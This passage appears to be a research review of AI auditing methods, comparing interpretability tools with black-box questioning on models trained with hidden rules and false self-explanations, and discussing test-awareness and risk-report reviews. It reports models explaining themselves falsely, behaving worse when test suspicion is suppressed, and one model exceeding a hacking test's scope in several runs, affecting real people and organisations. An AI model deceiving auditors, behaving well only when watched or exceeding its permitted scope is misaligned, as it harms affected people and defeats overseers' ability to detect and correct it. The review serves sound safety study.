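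The black-box results also have weaknesses. The best tool, which has the model continue plain text, suits models that learned their behaviour from documents. It succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of those models, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. For the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The scoring was also generous, since the agent could get nine guesses out of ten wrong without penalty, while a real auditor who made that many false accusations would soon lose credibility.

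### Telling internal evidence from better questions

Suppose an auditor studies a model's activations and discovers that it rejects loan applicants from one district. Asking the model might have revealed the same thing, so the discovery doesn't show that internal inspection was necessary. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. They argue that some apparent gains from internal tools may come from better questioning, and that a fair comparison has to control what the model reveals about itself.

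In one experiment, researchers trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model is given ten facts about a car, such as its colour and horsepower, and decides whether to buy it using a rule that depends on one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and the rest had no training in explanation. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the others.

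The paper also proves a limit on how much a tool can help:

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's answer to a new case X, D is the set of ten decisions, V is any explanation the model gives, and W is the tool's output. The mutual information I measures how much W adds about Y for someone who already has D, V and X.

To derive such a bound, suppose the auditor puts the chance of a "yes" at p before seeing the tool's output and at q afterwards. The best guess is right with probability max(p, 1 − p) before and max(q, 1 − q) after, so accuracy can't rise by more than the distance between p and q. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the information gained. Averaging over all possible outputs gives the formula.

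If the tool adds no information, the best possible accuracy can't rise. If it adds some, the limit is loose. A gain of 5 points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 units of information, while the full answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides 0.69. The limit also applies only to an ideal auditor. A real auditor that makes poor use of the ten decisions might do better even with a tool that adds no information, because the tool draws its attention to the right facts.

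| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (a refined gradient method) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
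| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points, and none of the other internal tools helped reliably.

To find out why, Zhong and colleagues measured how far each tool's scores for the different facts depended on whether the fact was part of the rule. This accounted for 56% of the variation in the scores from relevance patching, but no more than about 2% for the logit lens and the autoencoder methods. Almost half the variation in the logit lens's scores came from which fact was being scored. The logit lens and autoencoder methods mostly picked up what was in the input, whereas gradients showed what the model did with it. Probes are hard to interpret for the same reason, since they can detect information that the model doesn't use.

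Gradients were better at showing which facts mattered than at revealing the exact rule. For rules that used four facts, every method's predictions were right only 57–61% of the time. But relevance patching scored 57 out of 100 for naming the right facts, compared with 34 for the auditor with no tool. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses sex or race at all may care more about naming the right facts than about prediction accuracy.

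A simple program with no internal access was right almost as often as relevance patching. It searched for rules of the right form that fitted the ten decisions and combined their votes. It was right 77.1% of the time when there was no explanation and 78.5% when the explanation was false. Knowing what kind of rule to look for helped about as much as looking inside, but nobody would have that knowledge in a real audit.

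The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours and $600 trying to build a better auditor. It tested 78 variants, including many that used autoencoder features or attention weights, and gained only 1 or 2 points over relevance patching.

### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

These studies all rely on behaviours that researchers planted, and the planting method can decide the result. Szablewski and colleagues found that their activation oracles did much worse on models that had learned a behaviour from another model's outputs. They also compared seven ways of training the behaviour in directly, again keeping its frequency about equal.

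The usual way to add a new behaviour is to train a finished model a little more on it. The researchers also tried mixing the behaviour into a normal stage of the original training, which is closer to how an accidental fault would arise. Oracles identified the behaviour in only 10.8% of attempts on those models, compared with 41.1% across all the directly trained models. Rewriting the training examples also made a difference, even when the behaviour and the method stayed the same. Changing only the order of the examples made almost no difference, so chance in training doesn't explain the variation.

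Earlier work suggested that mixing unrelated text into the training data would make a planted behaviour harder to find and the test more realistic. In eight comparisons using oracles, this made the behaviour harder to find in two and easier in two, and made little difference in four. There is no simple recipe for a realistic model organism, and a method that finds a behaviour in one could miss the same behaviour in another.

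Careless training can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that training had damaged them. The models' ordinary conversation scored only 85.7% as well as the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original's. When asked to explain a decision, one model produced nothing, while a version retrained by a gentler method gave a reason.

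The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, its success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general-knowledge test. These are correlations in small models, but they suggest that part of the logit lens's poor performance in *Pando* reflects damage to the models. Wang and colleagues propose averaging the trained weights with the original ones, which keeps much of the behaviour and undoes some of the damage.

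### Behaviours that nobody planted

A better test would use behaviours that arose in ordinary training. The difficulty is that nobody knows their causes in advance, but an auditor can test a proposed cause by editing the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this:

1. Give a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collect 30 answers to each.
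2. Have a second model pick out surprising behaviours.
3. Have an agent propose causes and test them by changing the prompt and collecting new answers.
4. Have another model check whether the experiments support the explanation.

For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short piece of code that produces random numbers, answering 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The code's two settings were named "max" and "min", although "max" was not really a maximum. These names caused the error, which fell from 26 answers in 30 to 1 in 30 when the agent renamed the settings "a" and "b".

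The researchers then used the experiments to test tools for inspecting a model's internals. An auditor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated whether the change would substantially alter the behaviour. It could also query an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

None of the tools helped. Across 1,294 proposed changes for Gemma, their effects ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, depending on the tool and its settings, and none was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same with auditors from OpenAI and Google, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. A weak auditor is therefore a less likely explanation here than in *AuditBench*.

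Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. An oracle might mention parameter names and a range of numbers, both of which the auditor could already see in the conversation. For changes that affected the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder explicitly named the cause only 0.6% of the time.

Planted behaviours are easier to detect than ordinary errors because they tend to produce activations that don't fit the conversation. If a model's activations suggest submarines during a conversation about tax, an auditor has an obvious clue. Ordinary errors usually come from some feature of the prompt, so nothing in the activations looks unusual.

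The test's limits favour outside methods. The internal tools could only read activations, because an auditor who could steer or patch the model could nearly run the experiment instead of predicting its result. The study didn't try gradient attribution, the one internal method that helped in *Pando*. It also covered only behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of answers and that a change to the prompt could explain. Each investigation cost about $2, so an auditor trying to explain such a behaviour should edit the prompt and check the result. Internal tools matter more when no edit can settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. The tools' failure on the easier questions is evidence that they would also fail on these harder ones, but it isn't proof.

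Defenders of internal tools often argue that the tools are valuable because they suggest explanations nobody had thought of. The researchers checked this against four published cases from the work on natural language autoencoders. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated the prompts in its training data but not the answers. Two older Claude models, given only a description of each behaviour, usually included the published cause in their first three guesses. Four cases are too few to settle the argument. Someone also has to notice a behaviour before anyone can describe it, and a tool that scans many transcripts for odd activations could still help people notice it.

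### Internal inspection of released models

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 are among the clearest examples of internal inspection in a real assessment. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used internal tools to look for what the models didn't put into words, including suspicion of being tested, reasoning about how a grader would score an answer, and negative emotions. Nobody knows the right answers to check these findings against, so the cards mostly present them cautiously.

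The work on models' suspicion that they are being tested is the most useful to an auditor. Anthropic suppressed representations associated with that suspicion in Sonnet 4.5, and the model then behaved somewhat worse on some tests. Reading the transcripts could not have revealed this, and it matters for whether good test results will hold up in ordinary use. The method also intervenes on the model, so it avoids the main weakness of tools that only read activations. But suppressing a representation can affect others that overlap with it, so some of the change may have had a different cause.

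The most serious misconduct of 2026 came to light when an outside tester observed a model's behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5's hacking abilities on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off, and the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that these actions affected real people and organisations.

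*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four other break-ins that Anthropic found in records of its own tests. An AI search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The search missed some transcripts from models that also had internet access, and the fourth case emerged in August, while staff were collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

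The evidence of these incidents was in the transcripts, so they weren't hidden the way a planted behaviour is. The auditors struggled because there were so many transcripts, and looking at activations would not obviously have made the search easier. Auditors can't tell from a transcript whether a model really believed its instructions, which said it was in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

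In OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, too, researchers had already seen models misbehave after narrow training, and the persona features later helped to explain it. Of OpenAI's four outside assessors, only Goodfire focuses on models' internals. So far, the public record has more examples of internal inspection explaining a known fault than finding one that outside testing had missed.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

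In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on catastrophic risks from its models. It rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the previous edition, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written the next day.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. Some are that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects everything they do. Others concern safeguards, which Anthropic considers somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such a misalignment exists.

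Anthropic gives four kinds of evidence against unnoticed misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment assessment. Internal inspection is most relevant to the last. The report also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

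Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR in October, working from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training had worked. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, but this reason weakens as models become more capable.

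They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A method that may miss a serious problem provides little reassurance when it finds nothing. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and uses a method that would detect it 25% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 7.7%. A method with a 90% detection rate would lower it to 1.1%. *AuditBench* suggests that 25% is not too pessimistic for the hardest models, since the average success rate there was 22.2% even with ten guesses per run.

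Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
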